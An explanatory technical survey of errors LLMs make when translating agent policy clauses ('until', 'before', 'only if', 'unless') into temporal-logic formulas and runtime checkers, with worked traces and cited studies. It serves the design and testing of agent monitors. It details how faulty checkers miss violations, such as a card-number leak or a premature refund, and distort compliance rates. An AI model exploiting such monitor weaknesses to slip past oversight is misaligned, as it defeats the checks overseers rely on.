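# Recurring errors when language models formalize temporal and conditional policy clauses

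## Policy clauses, agent records and the checkers written from them

A policy clause is a single rule, written in ordinary prose, about what an AI agent must, may or must not do. Companies that let agents handle bookings, payments or customer accounts put such clauses in the policy documents they give them. The clauses tell an agent, for example, to send money only to known counterparties, not to modify basic-economy bookings, or to get the user's explicit confirmation before a destructive action. A computer cannot evaluate prose like this directly, so developers have large language models (LLMs) translate the clauses into logical formulas, rules or program code that can test an agent's conduct automatically. The translation may run without an error message and still differ in meaning from the original clause. Such mistranslations are frequent, and many involve small words such as "until",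 "unless", "only" and "not".

### Agents and their trajectories

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) divides such an agent into three parts: the model, a tool runner that executes calls such as a database lookup or a refund, and a runtime that passes text between them. The runtime searches the model's output for a tool call, passes it to the tool runner, formats the result and appends it to the model's input. The model then generates its next output from the extended input.

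A trajectory is the ordered record of one such run, containing the user's turns, the tool calls with their arguments, and the tool results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as events and orders them only partially, because several agents may act at the same time. A plain sequence is enough for one agent serving one customer. The agent's own assertions deserve less trust than the rest of the record. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from tool results and user turns, so an agent writing "the user has approved this" does not establish that the user approved.

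An invented clause will serve as the running example:

*Do not issue a refund until the user's identity is verified, unless the airline cancelled the flight.*

Each step of the illustrative trajectories holds exactly one event:

- **v**: the agent verifies the user's identity.
- **c**: a tool result confirms that the airline cancelled the flight.
- **r**: the agent issues a refund.
- **o**: anything else.

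Every refund needs a verification or an airline cancellation at some earlier step. The clause does not require the agent to pay refunds or verify anyone. If a customer asks about baggage and leaves, the run complies because the agent paid no refund. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that a conditional counts as true when its "if" part never holds.

### Three forms of checker

A checker is a formula, rule set or program that takes a trajectory and returns a verdict on whether the agent obeyed a clause. Some checkers grade finished runs. Others act as gates, which examine each proposed tool call before it executes and block it if it would break the clause.

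The oldest of the three forms is the temporal formula, a statement in a logic of sequences. Researchers were translating prose into such formulas long before agents existed, at first with hand-built grammars. By 2023, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues) was prompting general language models to do it. For the requirement that at every point two grants, g0 and g1, must stay mutually exclusive until a permission a arrives, it produced G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a), whose symbols the next subsection explains. *MENTOR* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It uses several LLM agents to translate a procedural manual into temporal formulas and separate constraints on argument values. The formulas cover the order of tool calls and the duties an agent must complete before it finishes. Because tasks and some tool outputs are free text, another LLM labels them with the events used in the formulas.

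In NOMOS, a rule over tool calls has five fields: an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a named condition (the predicate), and the policy sentence it came from. A precondition rule blocks a call until its condition holds, while a prohibition rule blocks the call for as long as its condition holds. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition on the flight-update tool with the condition that the cabin is basic economy. If no supporting fact is on file, a precondition rule blocks the call and a prohibition rule silently lets it pass, which is why Yu and colleagues' compiler favors preconditions for confirmations and authorizations. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a database query language. One of their rules denies an action if it sends data outside the organization, depends on untrusted input and also carries sensitive information.

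Ordinary program code is the most flexible form for a checker. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) give a policy document to a frontier LLM, which extracts the rules and writes a verification function for each. A separate component extracts the values these functions need from the agent's trace, by parsing tool calls or, for free-form reasoning, by querying the model. Each function returns true, false or, if the trace does not yet contain enough information, unknown. One variant of the system also generates a formal specification in the proof language Lean and machine-checked proofs that the code matches the specification. A person still has to check the specification against the policy text, because the proofs do not cover that step.

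### The temporal operators, and what happens when a run ends

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences using atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts such as "the agent issues a refund at this step". It has the usual operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), plus operators that specify at which steps in the sequence a statement holds.

| Operator | In words | On a run that ends |
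|---|---|---|
| G p, always | p holds at every step from now on | through the last step |
| F p, eventually | p holds now or at some later step | no later than the last step |
| X p, next | p holds at the next step | false at the last step |
| p U q, strong until | q happens at some point, and p holds at every step before it | q must happen before the run is over |
| p W q, weak until | p holds at every step before q, and q need never happen | if q never happens, p must hold through the last step |

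LTL entered computer science as a specification language for concurrent programs, and its standard semantics uses infinite sequences, but an agent's run ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), by De Giacomo and Vardi, gives the basic treatment of finite sequences. If the steps are numbered 0, 1, …, last, then p U q is true at step i when q is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, and p is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j. If q is true at step i, then p U q is true there whether or not p is. The paper's informal gloss on "until" reverses the two operands, but its formal clause is correct. F, G and W can then be derived: F p is "true U p", G p is ¬F¬p, and p W q is (p U q) ∨ G p.

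Strong until (p U q) and weak until (p W q) can differ on runs where q never occurs. If p holds at all three steps of a run and q holds at none, p U q is false and p W q is true. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) defines the finite version of weak until so that p holds until q occurs or until "the end of time", which for an agent is the end of the record.

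To formalize "next" over a finite run, a translator must choose between strong next and weak next. Suppose a hypothetical clause is "after a failed payment, the next step must be a message to the user", and a run ends at the failed payment. Under strong next, written X, the agent has violated the clause because no next step exists. Under weak next, the agent has complied, because weak next is true at the last step regardless of the condition it applies to. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) defines weak next as ¬X¬p and notes that the two versions coincide in ordinary LTL, which uses infinite sequences. A translator who learned LTL on infinite sequences therefore has no reason to expect a difference.

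Other formulas change meaning more on finite sequences. On an infinite sequence, G F p means that p keeps recurring forever, and F G p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite sequence both mean that p is true at the last step. Someone who wrote G F log for "the agent must keep logging its actions" would get a checker that tests only whether the final step was a log entry. The conditional form G(p → F q), which means that every p has a q at the same step or later, keeps its meaning on finite sequences and remains useful.

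A gate has the added difficulty of judging runs that are still in progress. If F p has not come true yet, it still may, and Bhat and colleagues' "unknown" verdict covers this case. *VIGIL*, a runtime monitor for agents (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), blocks the pending call when a prohibition or precondition fails, but waits until the run ends to give a verdict on an obligation that depends on a later step.

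### Too strong, too weak, or both

One can compare the three forms of checker by the set of runs each accepts. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) calls the set of finite traces that satisfy a formula its language. *Sapien* (2026) bases a policy notation on the same idea. A policy describes the allowed sequences of tool calls, and a new call may go ahead only if the history plus that call can still be extended to an allowed sequence.

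Let R be the set of runs that comply with the clause and C the set that a checker accepts. The checker is too strong if some run in R is missing from C, and its wrong verdicts on such runs are false alarms. It is too weak if C contains some run outside R, and those wrong verdicts are missed violations. A checker can have both faults at once, in which case neither set contains the other and the two are incomparable. Three faulty checkers for the refund clause show the possibilities:

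- **Checker A** requires an earlier verification for every refund, with no exception for cancelled flights.
- **Checker B** requires a verification or a cancellation somewhere in any run that has a refund, in any order.
- **Checker C** requires a verification somewhere in every run.

| Run | Correct verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o, o | complies | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| v, r | complies | accepts | accepts | accepts |
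| c, r | complies | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| r, v | violates | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| r | violates | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A is too strong, B is too weak, and C is both. All three give the correct verdict on the second and fifth runs, which a hurried developer would probably try first.

A few runs can prove that two checkers differ, but not that they always agree. *SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (2018) defines two formulas as equivalent when they have the same truth value on every finite trace. Evaluators compare a generated formula with a reference formula, the formalization they treat as correct, by testing implication in both directions. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) does this with the model checker NuSMV. If the generated formula implies the reference but not the reverse, it is strictly stronger. If only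 the reverse holds, it is strictly weaker, and if neither holds, the two are incomparable. The test is meaningful only when both formulas use the same atomic propositions. The result also depends on the semantics, because G F p and F G p are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones.

Palumbo and colleagues define two further notions for a whole policy. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule that represents it. Faithfulness means that the text justifies every generated rule. Bhat and colleagues call a similar pair completeness and soundness, but Danso and colleagues use those two words for the two directions of implication. For many prohibitions, poor coverage makes a checker too weak and poor faithfulness makes it too strong. But omitting a permission, or an exception like the one for cancelled flights, is a failure of coverage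 that makes a checker too strong.

Checking that every clause has a rule and every rule has a clause does not help much either. Palumbo and colleagues had an LLM pipeline translate an airline policy into Datalog five times and tested the results on three tasks that the pipeline had not used, with 75 trials in all. Eight trials failed, seven of them on one task where the translated policy blocked a cancellation. The main fault was a rule that required a covered reason for every cancellation, although the source policy makes the reason relevant only when the customer's eligibility depends on travel insurance. The rule was too strict even though the pipeline had linked each rule to a numbered requirement.

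### What a faulty checker does to a compliance rate

Many people see a checker's output only as the percentage of runs in which the agent complied. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and complies in 900 of them. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of compliant runs, and makes no other mistake, passes 855 runs and reports 85.5% compliance. One that misses 45% of violating runs, and makes no other mistake, passes 945 and reports 94.5%. A checker with both faults passes 855 + 45 = 900 runs and reports the correct rate of 90%, even though 90 of its verdicts are wrong and 45 of the 100 runs it flags are compliant.

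In general, with true compliance rate t, false-alarm rate a and missed-violation rate m, the measured rate is t(1 − a) + (1 − t)m. Checker errors can therefore also distort comparisons between agents. If a better agent raises true compliance from 90% to 95% while a and m stay the same, the rate measured by this checker rises from 90% to 92.5%, which is half the true improvement.

Li and colleagues' monitor caught 95.8% of the violations in 152 labelled agent runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were genuine. The reading of a disputed clause can change the number of violations counted by much more than the monitor's errors do. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's state-changing tool calls broke the policy on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Under a more permissive but also valid reading of the confirmation clause, the figure is 36.8%.

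### A map of the errors

Lists of translation errors often mix causes with effects. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorts failed translations into nine overlapping types. The largest, with 32 cases, is logic missing from the formula because the translation left out part of the requirement. Wrongly formulated propositions account for 29. Another type, with 23 cases, consists of formulas that may be true under conditions that violate the requirement. This type describes an effect, a formula that is too weak, and a missing phrase could be the cause. The map below separates the two, with mistakes on the left and their usual effects on the set of accepted runs on the right.

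| Error | Effect on the accepted runs |
|---|---|
| Strong until where the clause means weak until | Loses runs in which the awaited event never happens: too strong |
| "Eventually" in place of "until" | Gains runs with the events in the wrong order and may lose runs in which the event never happens: too weak, often both |
| "Unless" or "except" left out | Loses the excepted runs: too strong |
| "Only if" turned into "if" | Gains runs without the required condition and can lose runs that owed nothing: usually both |
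| Negation or quantifier with the wrong scope | Either direction, or both |
| Missing precondition | Gains runs that skipped the condition: too weak |
| Overly literal reading | Usually loses runs that complied in another form: too strong |
| Invented constraint | Loses runs the policy allows: too strong |

Whether a mistake makes the checker too lenient or too strict also depends on where in the clause it falls. If a refund needs both verification and a manager's approval, a checker that omits the approval accepts more runs than it should. If a rule covers only refunds above $500 and the translation drops the amount, the checker applies the rule to every refund and accepts fewer runs than it should.

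## Confusing "until", "before", "eventually" and "always"

Without its exception for cancelled flights, the refund clause is *no refund until identity is verified*. The correct formula is ¬refund W verified. It uses weak until (W) because the clause doesn't require verification to ever happen. The table compares this formula with three mistranslations. Each run has two steps, "end" is a step in which the agent closes the conversation, and bold marks a wrong verdict.

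| Run | Correct verdict | ¬refund W verified | ¬refund U verified | F verified | G(verified → F refund) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund, verify | violates | rejects | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| lookup, end | complies | accepts | **rejects** | **rejects** | accepts |
| verify, refund | complies | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| verify, end | complies | accepts | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |

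The run `lookup, end` contains neither a verification nor a refund. `¬refund U verified` wrongly flags it as a violation because strong until requires verification to occur. `F verified` wrongly flags it too, and also accepts the run `refund, verify` because "eventually" doesn't require verification to come before the refund.

G(verified → F refund) reverses the direction of the clause by requiring a refund after every verification. The checker therefore flags an agent that verifies a customer and then declines the refund. The formula correctly rejects the run "refund, verify", but only because no refund follows the verification. If the agent issues a second refund at the end, the formula accepts the run despite the premature first refund. It also accepts a run that consists of a single refund, since there is no verification to trigger the requirement.

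The formula p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q. Strong until therefore expresses the whole clause but adds an invented duty to verify, while F verified expresses only that invented duty.

### Strong until in place of weak until

English uses "until" for both strong until (U) and weak until (W), but many translation setups give the model only U. The nl2spec prompt (Cosler et al.) explains X, F, G and U. The LTL grammars in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen et al., 2025) and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker et al., 2025) also include U but not W. A model restricted to these operators can still express the refund clause as (¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund, but it has to add G ¬refund, which the English sentence does not contain.

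The worked examples also favor the strong until. In one example in the nl2spec prompt, the explanation is that a may not hold until b holds, and the answer is ¬a U b. Ma and colleagues list common benchmark pairs, including "Once the light is red, it must remain red until it turns yellow" with the formula G(red → red U yellow). A light that stays red for the rest of the record violates this formula. The weak form appears in their list only where the sentence spells it out, as in "c holds until a holds or always c holds". English and colleagues describe another translator that turns "You have an apple until you eat it" into a strong until, which, read literally, requires you to eat the apple.

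The strong reading of "until", which requires the awaited event to happen, does no harm in many of these sentences. An engineer who specifies a traffic light wants the yellow phase to arrive, and someone who tells an agent to retry a backup until it succeeds expects it to succeed. Policy clauses about agents are more often prohibitions, and a prohibition with "until" rarely implies that the awaited event will happen. A model that has learned the strong reading from robot commands and circuit requirements will also apply it to clauses where it is wrong.

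The effect of confusing strong until (U) with weak until (W) depends on when the checker runs. A gate that blocks refunds before verification makes the same decisions under either operator, because U and W differ only once a run has ended without a verification. But if a grader applies strong until to 1,000 finished support conversations, and 700 of them ended without a verification because nobody asked for a refund, it reports at least 700 violations.

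*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before execution by translating it into a finite-state model and testing it against formulas in computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that also quantifies over possible futures. One policy template applies when a host name comes from a language model that reads untrusted text. It requires that, on every path, the agent not isolate that host until it has called the confirmation tool. The template uses strong until, so a plan that extracts a host name for a written summary and isolates nothing would fail because it never calls the confirmation tool. The system would then return the counterexample to the planning model and ask for a repair, and the obvious repair is to add an unneeded confirmation call. The template shows that specialists also use the strong operator, but it is not evidence about model errors because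 people wrote it, and a security team might even want every such host confirmed.

Test runs can easily miss the difference. English and colleagues expand 43 sentence templates, 36 of them from nl2spec, into thousands of benchmark entries, each with one satisfying and one violating trace. For the refund clause, the natural pair would be verify, refund and refund, verify, and on both of these strong and weak until agree. (People who read formulas tend to err in the opposite direction: in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) the most frequent mistake in judging traces was to treat U as weak.)

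### The several meanings of "before"

"Verify the user before issuing a refund" has the same formula as the "until" clause. But "before" also appears in two other kinds of instruction, each with its own correct formula.

In an errand, "before" puts two goals in order. Ma and colleagues list F(landmark 1 ∧ F red) as the translation of "Swing by landmark 1 before ending up in the red room", so the robot must reach both places, with the red room at or after the landmark. Translating the refund clause the same way, as F(verified ∧ F refund), would produce a poor checker. It would wrongly reject the runs "lookup, end" and "verify, end" because the agent never issues a refund. It would also wrongly accept "refund, verify, refund" because the verification precedes the second refund, though not the first.

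When a rule requires an agent to do something before it finishes, "before" sets a deadline. Nikolaou and colleagues discuss a security team's rule that an agent must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. They formalize the closing part as "always, if the ticket is open, it is eventually closed". "Eventually" (F) is correct here because, on a run that ends, it already means "no later than the last step". If a model has learned this pattern from many such deadlines and applies it to the refund clause, it will write F verified.

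One way to choose among the three formulas is to consider whether the agent complies with the clause in a run where neither event occurs. The agent complies with the refund clause but fails the errand, and whether it meets the closing duty depends on whether anyone opened a ticket.

### "Always" and "eventually" exchanged

Danso and colleagues examined the incorrect formulas in their experiment and found that models occasionally wrote F ("eventually") for G ("always") or G for F. G p implies F p on any run with at least one step, so when the operator is at the front of the formula, writing F for G makes the checker too weak and the reverse makes it too strong.

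Confusing G ("always") with F ("eventually") can drastically change what a formula accepts. The clause *never send card numbers to an outside address* is G ¬leak. If it is written as F ¬leak, one step without a leak satisfies it, so an agent that leaks card numbers in forty steps passes if it does something harmless in another. In the other direction, *log the outcome of the call* is F log, and G log accepts only runs in which every step is a log entry.

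Swapping "always" and "eventually" is harder to see inside a conditional. *After a customer opts out, send no more marketing* is G(optout → G ¬marketing). If a model writes G(optout → F ¬marketing) instead, the checker can never report a violation, because the opt-out step contains no marketing message and so already makes the inner F true. Both formulas pass a syntax check, use the same propositions and differ in a single letter.

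### A missing "eventually"

The best-documented omission comes from an aerospace requirement that Ma and colleagues call Req01. In the "inertial navigation valid mode", it says, the output "will be set to" one of four navigation computations: reverse, low-velocity low-altitude, high-velocity or high-altitude. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for an LTL translation without giving it any examples. It produced a formula of this shape:

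G(valid_mode → (output = reverse ∨ output = low ∨ output = high_velocity ∨ output = high_altitude))

The reference formula has an F ("eventually") before each of the four alternatives, which gives the system some time to settle on a computation. GPT-4o's version omits the F, so one of the four outputs must be in place at every step at which the mode is valid. Since p implies F p, GPT-4o's formula is strictly stronger, and it rejects a system that enters the mode at one step and sets its output at the next. Ma and colleagues obtained consistent results with nl2spec.

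The case depends on how one reads "will be set to". Ma and colleagues treat the phrase as an implicit "eventually", but an engineer could also read the sentence as listing the outputs permitted in that mode, and GPT-4o's formula fits that reading better. A weakness of the reference formula is that it sets no deadline, so a system could emit some fifth output for an hour, then switch to one of the four, and still comply. The translation of Ma and colleagues' other example, an "unless" requirement, omits the until operator altogether, which is more clearly an error.

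Omitting the "eventually" operator, F, can make a checker for agent policies useless. The correct formula for *if a payment fails, the agent will notify the user* is G(fail → F notify). Without the F, the formula requires the notification to occur at the same step as the failure. If the record has only one event per step, this is impossible, so the checker flags every run that contains a failed payment, even when the agent notifies the user immediately afterward.

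### "Next" written for "later"

A model may use the wrong operator to formalize the delay between the failed payment and the notification. G(fail → X notify) requires the notification at the step directly after the failure. It accepts the run fail, notify but rejects fail, lookup, notify, where the agent looks up the customer's contact details first. Using X instead of F makes the checker too strong for a duty like this, because "at the next step" implies "at some step from now on", but not the reverse.

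X has the opposite effect on a prohibition. G(optout → X ¬marketing) bans marketing only in the step right after the opt-out and permits it from then on. The word "then" in a policy clause is little help to a translator, because in "if the payment fails, then notify the user" it may only introduce the consequence.

X also makes the verdict depend on how the software logs a run. If one system logs a tool call and its result as a single step and another logs them as two, G(fail → X notify) can be true of one log and false of the other, even though the agent behaves identically. F and U are less sensitive to an extra neutral step in the log. Even requirements written by engineers leave the choice between X and F open. For example, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* describes the structure of one of its test items as "Implication and X or F".

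### Past operators confused

A rule about what must come first can also be written with a past operator. The refund clause becomes G(refund → O verified), where O ("once") means that something is true now or was true at some earlier step. This formula is equivalent to ¬refund W verified but needs no until operator, and a gate can evaluate it when the call is made because it refers only to steps already on record. Danso and colleagues note that this makes the past-only part of LTL a popular choice for security properties, although nearly all translation models trained specifically for LTL support only future operators.

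Three other past operators matter here. Y p ("yesterday") means that p was true at the previous step. H p ("historically") means that p is true now and was true at every earlier step. p S q ("since") means that q was true at some step up to now and p has been true at every step after that one.

Danso and colleagues found models confusing related past operators, with Y and H as their example. Either one in place of O spoils the refund clause:

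- G(refund → Y verified) requires the verification at the step immediately before the refund. It rejects verify, lookup, refund.
- G(refund → H verified) requires a verification at every step up to and including the refund. With one event per step this is impossible, so the checker rejects every run that contains a refund.

The models also misplace past operators. Danso and colleagues report that "It previously held that if x1 was true then x2 was true before that" often led to incorrect nesting of Y and S, and they found precedence errors between past operators and implication. Bracket placement can change whether a formula is true. Suppose a payment fails at the first step of a run and the agent raises an alert at the second. At the second step, Y(fail → alert) is false because there was no alert at the step when the payment failed, but (Y fail) → alert is true because the payment failed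 one step earlier and the alert is raised at the current step.

Developers can avoid some of these choices by recording history as ordinary facts. Nikolaou and colleagues label each point in a plan with the tools the agent has already called. With such a label, the clause reduces to G(refund → already_verified), and a translator only has to place an "always" and an "if". The recorded history must still be correct, but program code maintains it in one place for every clause.

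### Operators nested in the wrong order

A formula can contain every correct operator and still attach them to the wrong parts of the sentence. Consider the clause *whenever a payment fails, notify the user* and the run lookup, fail, end, in which the agent never notifies anyone:

- G(fail → F notify) is false. At the second step a payment fails, and no notification follows.
- G fail → F notify is true. Its condition is that a payment fails at every step, and the lookup already refutes that.
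- F(fail → notify) is true. It needs one step at which either no payment fails or the agent notifies the user, and the lookup is such a step.

The two wrong formulas are equivalent. F(p → q) means F(¬p ∨ q), which is F ¬p ∨ F q. Since F ¬p is the same as ¬G p, this is G p → F q. Any run with at least one step that is not a failed payment satisfies it. Almost every real conversation contains such a step, so a checker built on either formula accepts nearly all of them.

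Another misplacement leaves the conditional outside the "always". Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, report an example in signal temporal logic, a variant of LTL for measured quantities in which operators carry time limits. The requirement concerns a 120-second maneuver that points an antenna. Throughout it, the pitch must stay under 1.2 degrees, and if the pitch exceeds 0.8 degrees it must fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. The reference formula and the model's formula are:

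- **Reference:** G[0,120]((pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5)))
- **Model:** G[0,120](pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5))

In the model's version, "always" covers only the 1.2-degree limit, so the recovery rule applies only at time zero. Suppose the pitch starts at 0 degrees, climbs to 1.0 at second 40 and stays there. The reference formula is false because the pitch never recovers, but the model's formula is true. The model's checker is therefore strictly weaker than it should be. In an agent policy, the same mistake would make the checker apply the conditional only to the first event of the conversation, usually the customer's greeting.

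The error came from the paper's own model, a four-billion-parameter system that Ye and colleagues had trained for this task. The model writes each formula as a tree of labelled nodes, and it placed the conditional on the wrong branch. Because the tree format removes any ambiguity about brackets, a stray parenthesis cannot explain the error.

Adding an unnecessary "always" can do as much harm as omitting a necessary one. Because many requirements begin with "at all times", a translator may put G in front of the refund formula out of habit. The result, G(¬refund W verified), restarts the waiting period at every step. On the trace "verify, refund", it fails at the second step because a refund occurs there and the verification is in the past. The formula is equivalent to G(¬refund ∨ verified), so with one event per step it forbids all refunds. CaMeLoT's host template also places an "until" inside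 an "always". This works if the condition about the host name is true only at the step that produces the name. If the condition stays true afterwards, the "until" restarts and the template forbids isolating the host even after a confirmation.

Danso and colleagues report that the main failure in their experiments was incorrect scoping and nesting of temporal operators. Models often changed the scope of phrases like "after the last state in which x1 holds". A policy might include such a phrase in the clause *after the last refund, do not open the card record again*. The run refund, open, refund complies because the agent opened the record before the last refund. A translation that loses "last" bans access after any refund and flags the run. Scope errors dominated again when Danso and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4.5 56 security requirements on matters such as session validity and repeated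 authentication. When the task was to judge whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, their models were reliable on single operators and made most of their mistakes on formulas with several nested ones.

Some sentences permit more than one nesting. "Fetch the file, then upload it while avoiding the public server" may ban the public server during the upload only or during the whole job. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences of this kind and asked for every reading. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a legitimate reading. The main fault in the others was an avoidance condition at the wrong temporal level or with the wrong time interval. Five sentences and one prompt are a small sample, and the paper warns that another prompt could change the result. Reference formulas can also be affected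 by this ambiguity. Ma and colleagues list "Navigate to the green room while avoiding landmark 1" with the formula F green ∧ G ¬landmark 1, which keeps the ban in force after the robot has arrived. If "while" covers only the journey, the right formula is ¬landmark 1 U green. Strong until is correct here because the command requires the robot to reach the green room.

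## Errors with "if", "only if", "unless" and "except"

Most policy clauses attach a condition to an action, and a translator has to decide which side of the arrow (→) the condition goes on. In p → q, p is a sufficient condition for q because p guarantees q, and q is a necessary condition for p because p cannot be true without q. English introduces a sufficient condition with "if" and a necessary one with "only if", so adding "only" reverses the direction of the implication.

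### The direction of the arrow

The clause *issue a refund only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours* makes a recent booking necessary for a refund. If within24 is a fact that is true at every step where the booking is less than 24 hours old, the correct formula is G(refund → within24). The reversed formula, G(within24 → refund), makes a recent booking sufficient, so it requires the agent to issue a refund whenever the booking is recent.

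| Run | Correct verdict | G(refund → within24) | G(within24 → refund) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day-old booking: lookup, refund | violates | rejects | **accepts** |
| One-hour-old booking: lookup, end | complies | accepts | **rejects** |
| One-hour-old booking: lookup, refund | complies | accepts | **rejects** |
| Three-day-old booking: lookup, end | complies | accepts | accepts |

The reversed formula rejects the third run even though the agent pays the refund, because the formula requires a refund at every step where the booking is recent, including the lookup step. Adding "eventually" does not help much. The formula G(within24 → F refund) still rejects a run in which the agent pays the refund and then closes the conversation, because the booking is still recent at the closing step and no refund follows.

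A duty to refund needs a triggering event. The clause *if a customer with a booking under 24 hours old asks for a refund, pay it* translates to G((request ∧ within24) → F refund). For this clause, G(refund → within24) gives wrong verdicts. It accepts an agent that ignores such a request, and it rejects one that refunds a three-day-old booking as a goodwill gesture, which the clause neither requires nor forbids.

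"Refund only if the booking is recent" and "no refund if the booking is not recent" mean the same thing, because G(refund → within24) is equivalent to G(¬within24 → ¬refund). A gate may still treat them differently if the booking time is missing from the record. In Yu and colleagues' rule format, the first wording suggests a precondition rule, which would block the refund, and the second suggests a prohibition rule, which would allow it.

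People reverse "only if" too. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) opens with this as an example of a common student error. In the study, a language model proposed small rewrites that turn students' wrong formulas into correct ones, and an algorithm then checked how many wrong answers each rewrite explains. One rewrite, which swaps the two sides of an implication, corrects a frequent answer to "Anna goes to the cinema, but Bob only goes if Celine does". Students write A ∧ (C → B) instead of A ∧ (B → C). The word order may contribute to the error, since "if" comes directly before "Celine" and "only" comes two words earlier. The data show that the wording is hard for students, but they don't measure how often models get it wrong. Ma and colleagues' error class for models, "conditional confusion", covers inverted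 conditionals and misread uses of "if" and "unless".

### When a formula is true for the wrong reason

An implication is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so G(p → q) is vacuously true on any run in which p never holds. That is useful in the correct refund formula, because an agent that pays no refund should pass.

The reversed formula passes vacuously on runs with old bookings, which are the only runs in which the agent could break the clause. Suppose 700 of 1,000 conversations concern old bookings and 300 concern recent ones. The reversed checker accepts all 700 and rejects all 300, assuming that each of the 300 contains at least one step other than a refund. The reported compliance rate is 70% whether the agent refunds every old booking or none of them, because the rate depends only on the share of bookings that are old.

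To find the runs that pass vacuously, one can replace q with false. G(p → false) is equivalent to G ¬p, so only runs in which p never occurs still pass. For the correct formula, these are the conversations without a refund, which is harmless. If the list instead contained old bookings, some of them refunded, a developer would see that the arrow points the wrong way.

### A permission turned into a duty

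For *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa had six language models translate 15 requirements from published software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The models did worst on requirement 6 (Req 6), for which only about one formula in six was correct. It allows a manual override except during EMCON and HERO, two military conditions that restrict radio emissions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced this formula, in which "&" stands for "and" and "!" for "not":

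G((a & !e & !h) -> Xp)

Here *a* means that automatic data terminal control mode is selected, *e* that EMCON is active, *h* that HERO is active, and *p* that manual override is permitted.

If EMCON is active and the system still permits an override, e is true, so the left side of the arrow is false and the implication is true. The same happens under HERO. The formula therefore never rejects a run for permitting an override in the two cases that the requirement singles out. More generally, p appears only on the right of the arrow and is not negated, so the formula can reject a run for a missing permission but not for an extra one.

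The X ("next") operator adds a fault that Newcomb and Ochoa do not discuss. Suppose automatic mode is on at step 1 with neither condition active, and EMCON begins at step 2. The left side is true at step 1, so the formula requires the system to permit an override at step 2, when EMCON is active and the requirement forbids one. On a finite record, the formula also rejects any run that ends in automatic mode with neither condition active, because there is no next step at which p could hold.

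Newcomb and Ochoa describe the mistake as an "if-then" used in the wrong direction. This is right if the requirement is about what operators do. An operator who may override is free not to, and LTL has no operator for "may", so a formula permits an action by not forbidding it. The only part of the requirement that can be checked is then the prohibition on overriding outside normal conditions, G(override → (¬e ∧ ¬h)). A formula that requires an override in normal conditions reverses the implication.

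The proposition p, however, describes a state of the system, in which override is permitted. A requirement document for a control terminal may well oblige the system to keep the override available. On that reading the requirement has two halves:

- **Availability:** G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → p)
- **Prohibition:** G((e ∨ h) → ¬p)

GPT-5-mini wrote the availability half, one step late, and left out the prohibition. The formula is wrong on either reading, but on this reading the error is a missing second implication. The prompt's allowed operators did not include "if and only if", so a model had to write out both implications.

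The same pattern causes more obvious problems in a policy for agents. An example is *agents may give a discount, except on gift cards and sale items*, where each step is one sale. A translation modelled on GPT-5-mini's formula, without the X, is G((¬giftcard ∧ ¬sale_item) → discount). It flags every agent that sells an ordinary item at full price, and it accepts a discount on a gift card. The correct formula is G(discount → (¬giftcard ∧ ¬sale_item)). Yu and colleagues' rules can only block tool calls, so they cannot express the invented duty to give a discount. A compiler can still get a rule backwards and block the permitted case.

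### "Unless" as a negated condition

The "unless" requirement that Ma and colleagues call Req02 is a harder case to judge. It concerns a navigation system that computes angles with two inertial modules. While it does so, the input attitude angle must be a weighted average of the two modules' angles, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". GPT-4o's formula and the reference formula, with shortened names, are:

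- **GPT-4o:** G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)
- **Reference:** G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

GPT-4o turned the two exceptions into negated conditions on the left of the arrow. Ma and colleagues find three flaws in the resulting formula. It has no "until", so it does not state that the averaging lasts until one of the exceptions occurs. It treats all three conditions as joint prerequisites, when only dual should trigger the rule. The model also started with the wrong list of conditions and built the rest of the formula on it. As with Req01, nl2spec gave consistent results.

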